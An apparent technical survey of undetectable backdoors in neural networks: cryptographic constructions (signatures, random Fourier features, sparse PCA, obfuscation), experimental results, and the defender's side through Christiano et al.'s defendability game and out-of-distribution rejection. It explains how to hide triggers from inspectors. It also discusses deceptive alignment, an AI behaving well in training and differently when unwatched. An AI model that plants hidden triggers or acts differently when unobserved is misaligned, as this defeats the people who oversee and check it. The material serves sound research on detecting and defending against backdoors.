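Neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, including one that checks signatures. The backdoored network needs no more layers than the original, unless the original has fewer than a fixed minimum. For one lattice-based signature scheme, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote the check as a four-layer network of threshold and sine units. They expect this network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they have no proof that an inspector couldn't recognise it.

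### Hiding the secret in the random numbers

To defeat an inspector who reads the weights, Snoogle can run the honest program and tamper only with its random numbers. The main example is the random Fourier features algorithm of Rahimi and Recht, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

1. Draw m random vectors g₁, …, gₘ, whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and m random phases b₁, …, bₘ between 0 and 1.
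2. Turn each input x into m features, φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).
3. Train a linear classifier on the features. The result is sign(Σ wᵢφᵢ(x)).

Snoogle changes only the vectors in step 1. It picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds s to the input.

Adding s increases gᵢ·x by gᵢ·s, which shifts the angle inside the cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π and so flips the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If gᵢ·s = 3.5, the feature becomes cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. All m features change sign together, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the weights are. The attack therefore works with any method of training the linear classifier, including methods designed for robustness. The score must not be too close to zero, because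 the products gᵢ·s are only approximately half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every valid input meets this condition, but if only some do, the backdoor still works on those.

The half-integer rule cuts the cloud of normal vectors into thin parallel slices, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. If the slices are close together, the mean and variance in the secret direction are almost the same as for the uncut cloud, and in every perpendicular direction the cloud is exactly normal. Methods that look for unusual variance therefore fail to find the backdoor.

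The hardness assumption concerns a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver sees pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of standard normal numbers, and has to decide whether z is uniformly random between 0 and 1 or follows the rule

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret unit vector, γ is now a large scaling factor, and e is a little random noise. Keeping only pairs with z near ½ gives the pancakes, with s = γu. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of such lattice problems for encryption that is meant to withstand quantum computers.

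The proof of undetectability starts with a batch of vectors of unknown origin, on which anyone can carry out steps 2 and 3 honestly. A test that recognised backdoored models would then let them tell whether the vectors came from a normal distribution or from pancakes. The same argument applies to an inspector who also sees the training data and all the random numbers.

The exact notion of a backdoor leaves out constructions like this one. Suppose D gives positive probability to every ball of inputs, and consider only networks whose scores stay away from zero. If two of these networks disagree at one point, they also disagree on a small ball around it, which has positive probability, so the memorization capacity is 0. But Snoogle delivers a different random network, in which every input has a partner with the opposite label, rather than an honest network altered on a few inputs. There is no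 separate set of triggers, since every input x is itself the result of adding s to x − s.

To keep the trigger small, Snoogle can use a secret vector s with few non-zero coordinates. With 10,000 input coordinates and one choice of parameters, the trigger changes 100 coordinates and s has length 20. The lattice problem then has dimension 100 instead of 10,000. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, so it doesn't show whether 100 is large enough to be secure.

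The backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other application too. Bogdanov and colleagues add that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The scale of the features makes this plausible. For honestly drawn vectors, the correlation between the features of two inputs at distance r is exp(−2π²r²), which is below 1% at r = ½. A random shift of that length makes the features almost unrelated to the original ones, so it may well flip the label. The key in the example above is 40 times as long as that shift, but it makes the result certain.

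### A simpler network with a weaker backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar attack on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The honest algorithm draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ, averages the values ReLU(gᵢ·x), and returns a positive label if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle gives the vectors a variance of 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret unit vector ν, which has fewer than about √d non-zero coordinates. To activate the backdoor, it adds λν to the input.

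Detecting such a direction from samples is the sparse PCA problem (principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for directions of high variance). Its presumed difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one in which someone has secretly linked every pair within a group of k nodes, if k is much smaller than the square root of the total number of nodes.

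For example, if an input has length 1, each gᵢ·x has a standard deviation of about 1, and the average ReLU value is about 1/√(2π), or 0.4. If the input has no component along ν, the trigger raises the standard deviation to √(1 + λ²(1 + θ)). With λ = 2 and θ = 1, this is 3, and the average rises to about 1.2. If the threshold is between 0.4 and 1.2, the trigger changes the label from negative to positive.

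In this sketch, the trigger can only change labels from negative to positive, and the argument assumes a suitable threshold. The hardness assumption implies only that an inspector's advantage tends to zero, which is weaker than being negligible.

The honest network also learns very little. The average of many such ReLU values is close to ‖x‖/√(2π), so the network essentially compares the length of the input with a threshold. Anyone can flip a negative label by making the input longer. Reaching a standard deviation of 3 takes an added perpendicular vector of length √8, or about 2.8, without the key and a vector of length 2 with it, so the key shortens the required vector by less than a third.

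### Obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, doesn't directly apply to hiding the check in the signature construction. It guarantees that if two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. But h and h′ compute different functions, because their outputs differ on triggered inputs.

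*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) gives a general strategy for planting backdoors in networks obfuscated in this way. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the inspector has the architecture and weights.

A standard cryptographic argument shows how this can be possible. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Snoogle can add a branch to h that changes the output only if part of the input is a seed that generates a fixed string c. If c is truly random and twice as long as a seed, almost certainly no seed generates it. The branch then never changes the output, so the program computes h exactly, and its scrambled version is indistinguishable from scrambled h. If Snoogle instead generates c from a secret seed,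 anyone who knows the seed can trigger the branch. An efficient test that detected this change would also break the generator.

The clean models in this comparison are obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a firm may reasonably obfuscate its networks to protect proprietary information. Bogdanov and colleagues object that requiring obfuscated circuits even in the clean models makes those models less natural, and that the construction is far from practical. A bank that expects an ordinary trained network could refuse an obfuscated one without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the attack to language models, assuming the existence of steganographic functions, which hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

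### Sparse secrets in pretrained networks

Two papers from May 2026 adapt the sparse PCA idea to modern image classifiers. The weights of these networks aren't freshly drawn from a normal distribution, so the papers have to describe a clean model another way.

Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained network and change some of its final layers by adding dense normal noise and a random component along a secret sparse direction. A trigger in the image produces a signal along that direction, which the altered layers carry to the target label. The clean models in the comparison are the noisy copies introduced earlier, which have only the dense noise. An inspector who subtracts the original weights still has to decide whether the remaining noise contains a sparse direction, which is the sparse PCA problem again. By the theorem, every efficient test has an advantage that tends to zero as the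 layers get wider. The theorem can't guarantee a negligible advantage, because some known sparse PCA algorithms run in subexponential time.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noisy copies are not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a sound detector has to accept every model that behaves cleanly, however it was made, and that the noisy copies behave like the original. A detector that can't tell the backdoored models from these copies must then either miss backdoors or flag clean models. This argument applies to detectors that must never flag a clean model. A model repository could instead reject weights with unexplained noise, though it would also reject a few harmless models.

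The claim that the copies behave identically is also stronger than its assumption supports, because the assumption requires a clear margin between labels only on nearly all ordinary inputs, and backdoors concern the remaining inputs. In the experiments, the original and noisy networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of samples.

The table shows average results over ten runs on everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). ConvNet and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

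| Data and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
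| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling the backdoored networks from the noisy copies, where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring accuracy on held-out images is much simpler and would often have worked better. On SVHN, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.3% (standard deviation 0.3 points) and the backdoored versions 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points), so this test would separate most of these runs. The theorem rules out such a test only in the limit of very wide layers, and these convolutional networks are evidently not wide enough for it to apply. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy is almost no help in telling the two apart.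 An inspector who has never seen the original network may also not know what accuracy to expect.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference distribution but also give up the proof. They strengthen the network's response to a direction that separates two classes in its own internal representation, rather than to a random secret direction. An inspector could estimate this direction, so the sparse PCA proof doesn't apply. They instead conjecture that no practical test can recognise the change, because trained weights already contain so much structure that one more strong direction doesn't stand out. The conjecture covers only clients who can't train clean models for comparison.

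The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes. In the backdoored networks, the trigger caused 85% to 100% of source-class images to be classified as the target class, and the detector Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoors. However, the same triggers had success rates from 0% to 96% on the clean networks. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%. For cars and trucks, it raised the rate only from 91% to 95%, so most of the attack's success came from a weakness the clean network already had.

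### Statistical undetectability, with a different kind of trigger

All the white-box guarantees so far assume that the inspector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this assumption for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random normal matrix A, which training leaves unchanged and which compresses n numbers to a much smaller number m.
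- The inputs are integers from a bounded range.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink distances by more than a fixed factor.

Snoogle picks a random vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws A so that Az is extremely close to zero. For every input x, x and x + z then give almost the same output. Multiples of z also work, since adding 50z moves every coordinate by 50 but changes the first layer's output by only 50 times the tiny amount that adding z does.

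Drawing A this way makes matrices with many such vectors more likely, because each vector is another way to produce the matrix. The density of A is exactly the normal density multiplied by a term proportional to the number of these vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number is nearly the same for most matrices, so the distortion is small. No test, however long it runs, can have an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also give an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the bound is close to the best possible.

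With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if half of all models had backdoors, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would guess correctly at most 55% of the time. That 5-point advantage over chance is far from negligible by cryptographic standards, but it isn't much use for judging one model.

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z by trying all possibilities, but that wouldn't prove tampering, because honest matrices almost always have such vectors too. The honest and backdoored models therefore hardly differ in their properties. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody can find such a vector efficiently, but Snoogle already knows one. In the example, this lets it bring outputs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times closer together than an ordinary change of the same size would. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a model's trainer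 could use this knowledge as proof of ownership.

However, this backdoor doesn't let Snoogle choose the label. A customer with an approved application could change every field and remain approved, but a refused customer gains nothing, because the altered application would also be refused. The backdoor could still cause harm in a system that has to notice differences between inputs. In an experiment with images of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than switching to another picture of an ankle boot did.

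### Deciding whether a trigger exists

An inspector might settle for knowing whether there is a trigger at all. Suppose that inputs consist of yes-or-no features and that customers can fill in some fields of the form freely. A setting p of those fields is a patch trigger if the network approves every application that contains it, whatever the remaining fields x say. The inspector then has to decide whether

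there is a p such that, for all x, N(p, x) = approve,

where N is the network. For problems in the class NP, a proposed solution is easy to check. Here even checking is hard, because the inspector has to rule out a counterexample among all possible values of x. Problems of the form "there is a p such that, for all x, …", with an easily checked condition at the end, make up the second level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

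The patch problem is complete for that level, meaning it is as hard as any other problem there. The proof is short for yes-or-no features. A ReLU unit can compute "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1) and "not a" as ReLU(1 − a), so a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula in p and x. A value of p is a patch trigger for this network exactly when it makes the formula true for every x. Deciding whether such a p exists is the standard complete problem for the second level.

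Therefore, no efficient algorithm can solve the problem for every ReLU network unless P = NP. As with 3-SAT, this worst-case result doesn't give Snoogle a way to generate hard cases with known triggers. Lattice problems are unusual because of proofs that certain random cases are hard if the worst cases are. Nobody has such a proof for any NP-complete problem.

A perfect solver for the patch problem would not protect the bank either. In the signature construction, each signature is valid for only one application, so generally no single setting of the reference field works for every application. The solver could correctly report that the network has no patch trigger even though Snoogle could still sell approvals.

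### What the hypothesis class and the training algorithm must provide

Some of these attacks need random choices in training. Without them, a bank that holds the training data could rerun the algorithm and compare the results, as it can with decision lists. In the random Fourier features algorithm, each run draws m(d + 1) random numbers, and Snoogle can hide the secret among them. If the bank supplied these numbers, Snoogle could not hide the secret there.

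Random choices alone aren't enough to hide a backdoor, however. Snoogle's choice of terms in the greedy algorithm could pass for an honest run, but anyone who read the resulting 1-decision list could still see who got the fee waiver. To conceal what the classifier does, Snoogle needs a class in which some question about a function's behaviour is hard to answer even with the function's full description.

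Whether a class of models can hide a backdoor depends on what must stay hidden. A linear classifier can't hide an input with a given label, because anyone can find one from the signs of the weights. But Bogdanov and colleagues also cover first layers with a fixed number of rows, including a single row, which is one linear score with random weights. Under a stronger lattice assumption, Snoogle can know a vector of 1s and −1s that leaves this score almost unchanged, while nobody else can efficiently find one that changes it nearly as little.

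## Can a defender with unlimited computing power recognise a trigger when it arrives?

A defender who can't find a trigger by studying a model can wait until somebody uses one, and then judge only that input. Christiano and colleagues modelled this as a game and worked out how often a defender with unlimited computing time can win.

### The game

Inputs are strings of n bits, F is the hypothesis class, and ε is a tolerance that both players know.

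1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D and an original function f in F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* in F. It is valid if f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She should accept f with its random input and reject f* with x*. If she receives an f* that isn't valid, she wins whatever she does.

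The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ, where guessing wins with probability 1/2.

In the bank example, Snoogle already has an honest classifier when a random customer offers it a bribe. Snoogle may rewrite the classifier to flip that customer's decision, but it may change at most a fraction ε of ordinary decisions. The bank has to tell the briber's application from an ordinary one.

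The defender can read the function she receives and draw as many inputs from D as she likes, but the labels come from that same function. The bank therefore needs past applications to run through Snoogle's classifier, but it doesn't need their correct labels. The attacker writes f* directly. As Kaneko notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, someone who only poisons data cannot do this.

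### Why the trigger is random

Christiano and colleagues use a very small class to show why the order of the moves matters. Each function in it outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. The VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 on two different strings.

Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing f. He would choose an f that outputs 1 only at x* and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random string, thereby removing a backdoor from f instead of inserting one. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. In both cases, the defender receives a function with a random special string and a random input that is almost certainly a different string. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have the same distribution, so no method wins more than half the time.

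In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f first. Let z be the string on which f outputs 1. The trigger x* almost certainly differs from z, and then the only function in the class that disagrees with f at x* is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function she is given outputs 1 on the input she receives. She errs only if a random draw hits z, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

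An attacker who could choose the trigger would be at least as strong as one who sees it early, since he could draw it at random and then pick f. A low VC dimension would not protect the defender from either attacker.

### The theorem

Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Their proof gives explicit constants. One method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and one attacker holds every method to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that neither figure falls below ½. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

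The table applies these constants to d = 20, which is the VC dimension of 1-decision lists with 19 features.

| ε | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Confidence no method can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.97% | 99.999% |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 70% | 99.05% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 90.5% |
| 0.06 | 50% | 50% |

The defender is guaranteed to do better than guessing when ε is below 1/600. The attacker can reduce the defender to guessing when ε is 1/19 or higher. The constants in these results don't settle what happens between those values.

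### Predicting the original label

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. If she knew f(x′), she could compare it with f′(x′) and win. She doesn't have f, but f′ agrees with it almost everywhere, so she can try to predict f(x′) from the values of f′ at other inputs. The proof uses a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 random examples labelled by a function in F, the method mispredicts the label of another random input with probability at most d/m.

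The defender draws m − 1 inputs from D, labels them with f′ and uses them to predict the label of x′. She repeats this r times with fresh inputs and rejects x′ if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′). Steve Hanneke and colleagues had used the same kind of vote against data poisoning in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022).

If the defender holds f*, a prediction can fail because her sample includes an input on which f* and f disagree, and so contains a label the attacker altered. It can also fail when every label is right, because the prediction method makes a mistake on x*. A larger sample makes such mistakes rarer but is more likely to contain an altered label. To balance the two risks, the proof sets the sample size m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance that a sample contains an altered label to at most 1/5.

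For half the votes to be wrong, at least a quarter must fail for the same reason. Altered labels affect the samples independently, so the chance that they spoil a quarter of the votes is at most e^(−r/200), and the defender can make this as small as she likes by voting more often. Voting is less help against ordinary prediction mistakes, because every vote concerns the same input. If the method usually gets x* wrong, most of the votes will be wrong together. The average error of d/m still limits how common such inputs can be, and the chance of a trigger on which a quarter of the votes fail in this way is at most 4d/m. When the defender holds f, the corresponding chance that she wrongly rejects is at most 2d/m. Each case occurs half the time, so the total failure probability is at most

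3d/m + ½e^(−r/200).

This step also requires the trigger to be random, because d/m is an average over inputs from D. An attacker who could choose x* would pick an input that the method gets wrong.

With d = 20 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and 3d/m is about 3 in 10,000. About 2,000 votes make the other term negligible, for a total of 400 million inputs. Up to about 400 of these may have altered labels, so a defender who learned from all the inputs at once could be training on altered labels. If the inputs are split into 2,000 samples, about 82% of the samples contain no altered label. With ε = 0.01, each sample has only 20 inputs and the failure bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

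The prediction method takes exponential time, so a practical defender needs a faster one, which is available for some classes and not for others. Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't learn from samples in this way. The defender picks a random function h from F, giving each candidate a weight proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · Pr[h(x) ≠ f′(x)]),

where P is a suitable starting distribution over F. She accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′). With m = 1/ε, replacing f by f* changes the probability of choosing any given h by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The attacker's edit can therefore raise the chance of a wrong label at x* by no more than that factor. The failure probability is at most proportional to dε·log(1/(dε)), slightly worse than with voting, but she needs only one draw. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest that random noise around the given weights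 might be a cheap approximation.

### An attack that no defender can beat

A form with 19 boxes shows why the confidence has to fall as d grows. Suppose each customer either ticks exactly one box, with probability ε for each box, or leaves the form blank. A 1-decision list with one rule per box can assign any combination of labels to these 20 inputs.

The attacker builds a classifier f that refuses everyone who ticks nothing, and he sets the label for each box by tossing a fair coin. If the random trigger x* has box 7 ticked, he flips the rule for box 7 to get f*, which changes only a fraction ε of ordinary decisions. A flipped fair coin toss is still a fair coin toss, so to the defender f* with x* looks exactly like f with an ordinary customer who ticked box 7. She can safely accept blank forms as ordinary, but she can only guess about the rest. With ε = 0.01, 19% of customers tick a box,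 and she wins at most 90.5% of the time.

The coin tosses represent a bank whose exceptions can't be predicted from its decisions about other customers. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* uses a similar construction, with one common input and d − 1 rare ones. An attacker who may change a fraction η of the training data can often relabel every copy of a rare input, which forces an average error of at least η(d − 1)/16.

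These results assume that the class contains the original function. A bank that used simple lists to predict the labels of a complicated network would violate this assumption. For data poisoning, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that when no function in the class fits perfectly, the best achievable excess error is proportional to √(dη), and that learners must make random choices to achieve it. If dη is 1 in 10,000, its square root is 1 in 100, so the assumption may matter a great deal.

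### A fixed trigger can slip through the average

The theorem limits the defender's average failure rate over random triggers, but doesn't guarantee that she will catch any particular backdoor. If one application in a million includes cents, Snoogle's cents rule stays within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and for d = 20 the failure bound is 3 in 10,000. A trigger drawn at random from D would include cents just as rarely, so the defender could miss every trigger with cents and still satisfy the bound.

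Whether the vote catches this rule depends on the learner. Most samples of 200,000 applications contain no amounts with cents, so a decision list that fits whole-dollar requests may classify requests with cents either way.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the application that motivated their work. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. The inputs on which such a system misbehaves would not be chosen at random. They also argue that learning a replacement from samples is unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem.

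### Triggers outside the support

Now let ε = 0, so that f* may not change any ordinary decision. On a finite domain, every trigger x* drawn from D has positive probability. A function that differs from f at x* therefore changes ordinary decisions with at least that probability and can't be a valid f*, so the defender wins by accepting every input.

This easy win doesn't help the bank if Snoogle uses cents as the trigger and nobody else ever asks for cents. The trigger is then outside the support of D. The game doesn't allow Snoogle to choose such a trigger, so the theorem doesn't apply.

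Nor can the defender recover the original label by learning from D. Let g and h be two functions in the class that agree on the whole support but give different labels to x*. There are two possible histories:

- The honest classifier was h, and Snoogle delivered g.
- The honest classifier was g, and Snoogle delivered it unchanged.

In both histories, the defender holds g and x*, and her samples from D have the same labels. Any method she uses therefore predicts each label for x* with the same probability in both. The original label is h(x*) in one history and g(x*) in the other, so a method that is right with probability q in one is right with probability 1 − q in the other. More samples don't help, because g and h fit all of them. Running g on inputs that never occur doesn't help either, because the answers are the same in both histories.

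On the fee-waiver form, nobody ticks both "student" and "retired". Let h be "always charge", and let g be AND, which waives the fee only when both boxes are ticked. If a customer does tick both, a learner that prefers short lists predicts "charge", so the vote flags g's answer as a backdoor. The flag is correct if Snoogle tampered with the list, but a false alarm if the bank always meant to waive the fee for retired students.

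The symmetry can arise even in a class that contains only these two functions, which has VC dimension 1. It disappears if every function in the class that labels ordinary inputs correctly gives x* the same label, meaning that the memorization capacity for x* is 0. This is the case for 1-decision lists when the honest classifier is OR.

### Rejecting foreign inputs

A defender who knows the support of D can send any input outside it to a human reviewer, even if she doesn't know the right label. This catches every trigger outside the support and never delays an ordinary customer. Pichler and colleagues extend their lower bounds to detectors that judge a single input, again with an exception for triggered inputs that can never occur under D.

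Usually, though, the bank has only samples and must infer the support from them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this can be impossible even when ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many supports. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove impossibility theorems but note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

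Garov and Chaudhuri show that further assumptions can make the problem solvable. Their basic procedure accepts an input only if the sample and the assumptions together imply that it isn't foreign, so it never accepts a foreign input but may reject ordinary ones. If foreign inputs are always more than a distance τ from the support, the procedure accepts everything within τ of a past input. If the support is convex and D has a density, it accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the past inputs. In both cases the share of ordinary inputs it rejects tends to zero as the sample grows. If the bank knows a limit on the size of the support, it can calculate in advance how many samples it needs under the distance assumption, but it can't do so under the convexity assumption, even with such a limit.

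For yes-or-no features, the bank might assume that the support follows simple rules, such as "never cents" or "never both student and retired". Sets defined by such rules belong to an intersection-closed class, in which the overlap of any two sets is also in the class. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists other examples, including boxes with sides parallel to the axes and linear subspaces. The closure algorithm, described in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), returns the smallest set in the class that contains all the positive examples. If the bank treats its past applications as the positive examples, this set always lies inside the true support, so the bank again rejects every foreign input.

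If a form has 20 features and each rule concerns one or two of them, there are 800 possible rules. The bank keeps every rule that none of its m past applications violates, so it wrongly rejects a new customer only if that customer is the sole violator of some rule among all m + 1 applications. Each rule has at most one sole violator, so the expected share of customers wrongly rejected is at most 800/(m + 1), which is about 8% with 10,000 past applications and 0.08% with a million. More generally, to keep false rejections below a share α with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/α, where d is now the VC dimension of the class of possible supports. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure algorithm achieves this rate for every intersection-closed class. The rate matches a previously known lower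 bound up to constant factors.

These rejections affect unusual customers whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. The bank could reject fewer people by abstaining only where the functions that fit its data disagree. If it assumes nothing about the support, it can accept only exact copies of past applications. The bank would then reject almost everyone if the form required each customer to enter a random 100-bit reference code.

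Rejection also stops working when a trigger is rare but possible and the defender has enough data to have seen it. If one application in a million includes cents, a bank with 10,000 past applications has probably never seen one, so it keeps the rule "never cents" and catches Snoogle's customers. It also rejects the few honest people who ask for an exact amount. A bank with five million applications has almost certainly seen cents, so it drops the rule and lets the trigger through.

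## In which classes can a trigger be recognised in polynomial time?

The voting defence works for any class if ε is small enough compared with the VC dimension, but its prediction method takes exponential time, so a bank can't use it on an application form with hundreds of features. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study a version of their game in which the defender must decide in polynomial time.

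### Efficient defendability

A hypothesis class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a defender running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ can win against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. Each function must also have a description of polynomial length, because the defender has to read it.

The limit on ε restricts the attacker, who may change at most a fraction ε of ordinary decisions. Without this limit, almost no class would qualify. For example, if the VC dimension is 101 and ε is 1%, no defender can do better than guessing against the attacker from the previous section, however long she computes. But a method that works only for an exponentially small ε, such as 2⁻ⁿ, isn't enough.

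The table shows what the known results imply for five classes.

| Class | Distribution of inputs | Efficiently learnable from random examples? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-decision lists, k fixed | any | yes | yes |
| 2ⁿ random functions | any | no | yes |
| Decision trees with polynomially many leaves | uniform | unknown | yes |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | any | no, under a cryptographic assumption | unknown |
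| Circuits of polynomial size | any | no, under a cryptographic assumption | no, under stronger cryptographic assumptions |

### Relearning the classifier

If an efficient algorithm can PAC learn a class, the class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same voting procedure as before but replaces the exponential-time prediction method with the learner. For each vote, she trains a hypothesis on m fresh inputs labelled by the delivered function f′.

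To reach confidence 1 − δ, she sets both the learner's error and its chance of failure to δ/12. A hypothesis trained on correct labels then mislabels a random input with probability at most δ/6. By the same calculation as for the original vote, these mistakes add at most 3 · δ/6 = δ/2 to her chance of losing. With slightly more than 200 · ln(1/δ) votes, altered labels add less than another δ/2, provided that each sample contains an altered label with probability at most 1/5, which holds whenever ε is below 1/(5m).

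Christiano and colleagues' proof sets the sample size m above 1/(5ε), which is exponential in n when ε = 2⁻ⁿ. The defender can instead keep m at the polynomial size the learner needs, because a smaller ε only makes altered labels rarer.

For fixed k, Rivest's greedy algorithm efficiently learns k-decision lists, so the class is efficiently defendable. The algorithm always finds a k-decision list that fits the defender's samples, because f′ is itself such a list and fits all of them.

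Suppose the bank's form has 100 yes-or-no features and k = 1. Rivest's counting argument gives a sample size of about 109,000 for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, so each list mislabels a random input with probability at most 2%. With 1,000 votes, the defender wins at least 93.6% of the time, provided that Snoogle changes no more than one ordinary decision in 545,000. The exponential-time method needs a sample size of only about 5,050 for the same 2% error, so it still works if Snoogle changes one decision in about 25,000. Part of this difference arises because the counting argument overestimates how many samples the greedy algorithm needs.

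For k = 3, the same form has about 1.3 million terms, so computing with it is slow but feasible. The number of terms grows roughly as nᵏ, so the argument fails if k grows with n.

The result for k = 3 is consistent with the earlier finding that deciding whether any input reaches the default of a 3-decision list is NP-complete, because the run-time defender doesn't have to search for a trigger; the customer brings her one. Likewise, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that the patch problem is hard for ReLU networks, but this doesn't settle how hard it is to recognise a given trigger.

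### Classes that are easier to defend than to learn

A class can be efficiently defendable even if it cannot be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, in which every program can read the same unlimited table of random bits. Their class has 2ⁿ functions, one for each n-bit key. A program evaluates a function by joining its key to the input and looking up the bit stored under the combined string, so different functions use separate parts of the table.

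Under uniform inputs, two such functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. An attacker who has committed to one of them therefore cannot switch to another function in the class without exceeding the tolerance ε, so the defender wins by accepting everything. If D is concentrated on a few inputs, changing the label of any one of them also exceeds ε.

Learning these functions is impossible because the learner can output far too few hypotheses. Take n = 40 and a learner that runs for 1.5⁴⁰ steps, or about 11 million. It can write at most about 11 million bits, so it has at most about 2^(11 million) possible outputs. The chance that a given output agrees with a random function on three quarters of the 2⁴⁰ inputs is at most e^(−2³⁷), and 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Almost certainly, no possible output agrees that well with any function in the class.

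Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which a backdoor always exists, because a defender who wins only because the attacker has no valid backdoor to insert hasn't recognised a trigger. Each function in the new class is described by a key, a special input and a label for that input. The function returns that label on the special input and follows the key's random function everywhere else. Under uniform inputs, the attacker keeps the key and makes x* the special input, with the wrong label. This changes at most two of the 2ⁿ labels, one at x* and one at the previous special input.

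The defender reads the function's description and rejects if it makes an exception for the input she received. An honest input is the exception with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. She can recognise the exception even though she can't predict what the function should output there.

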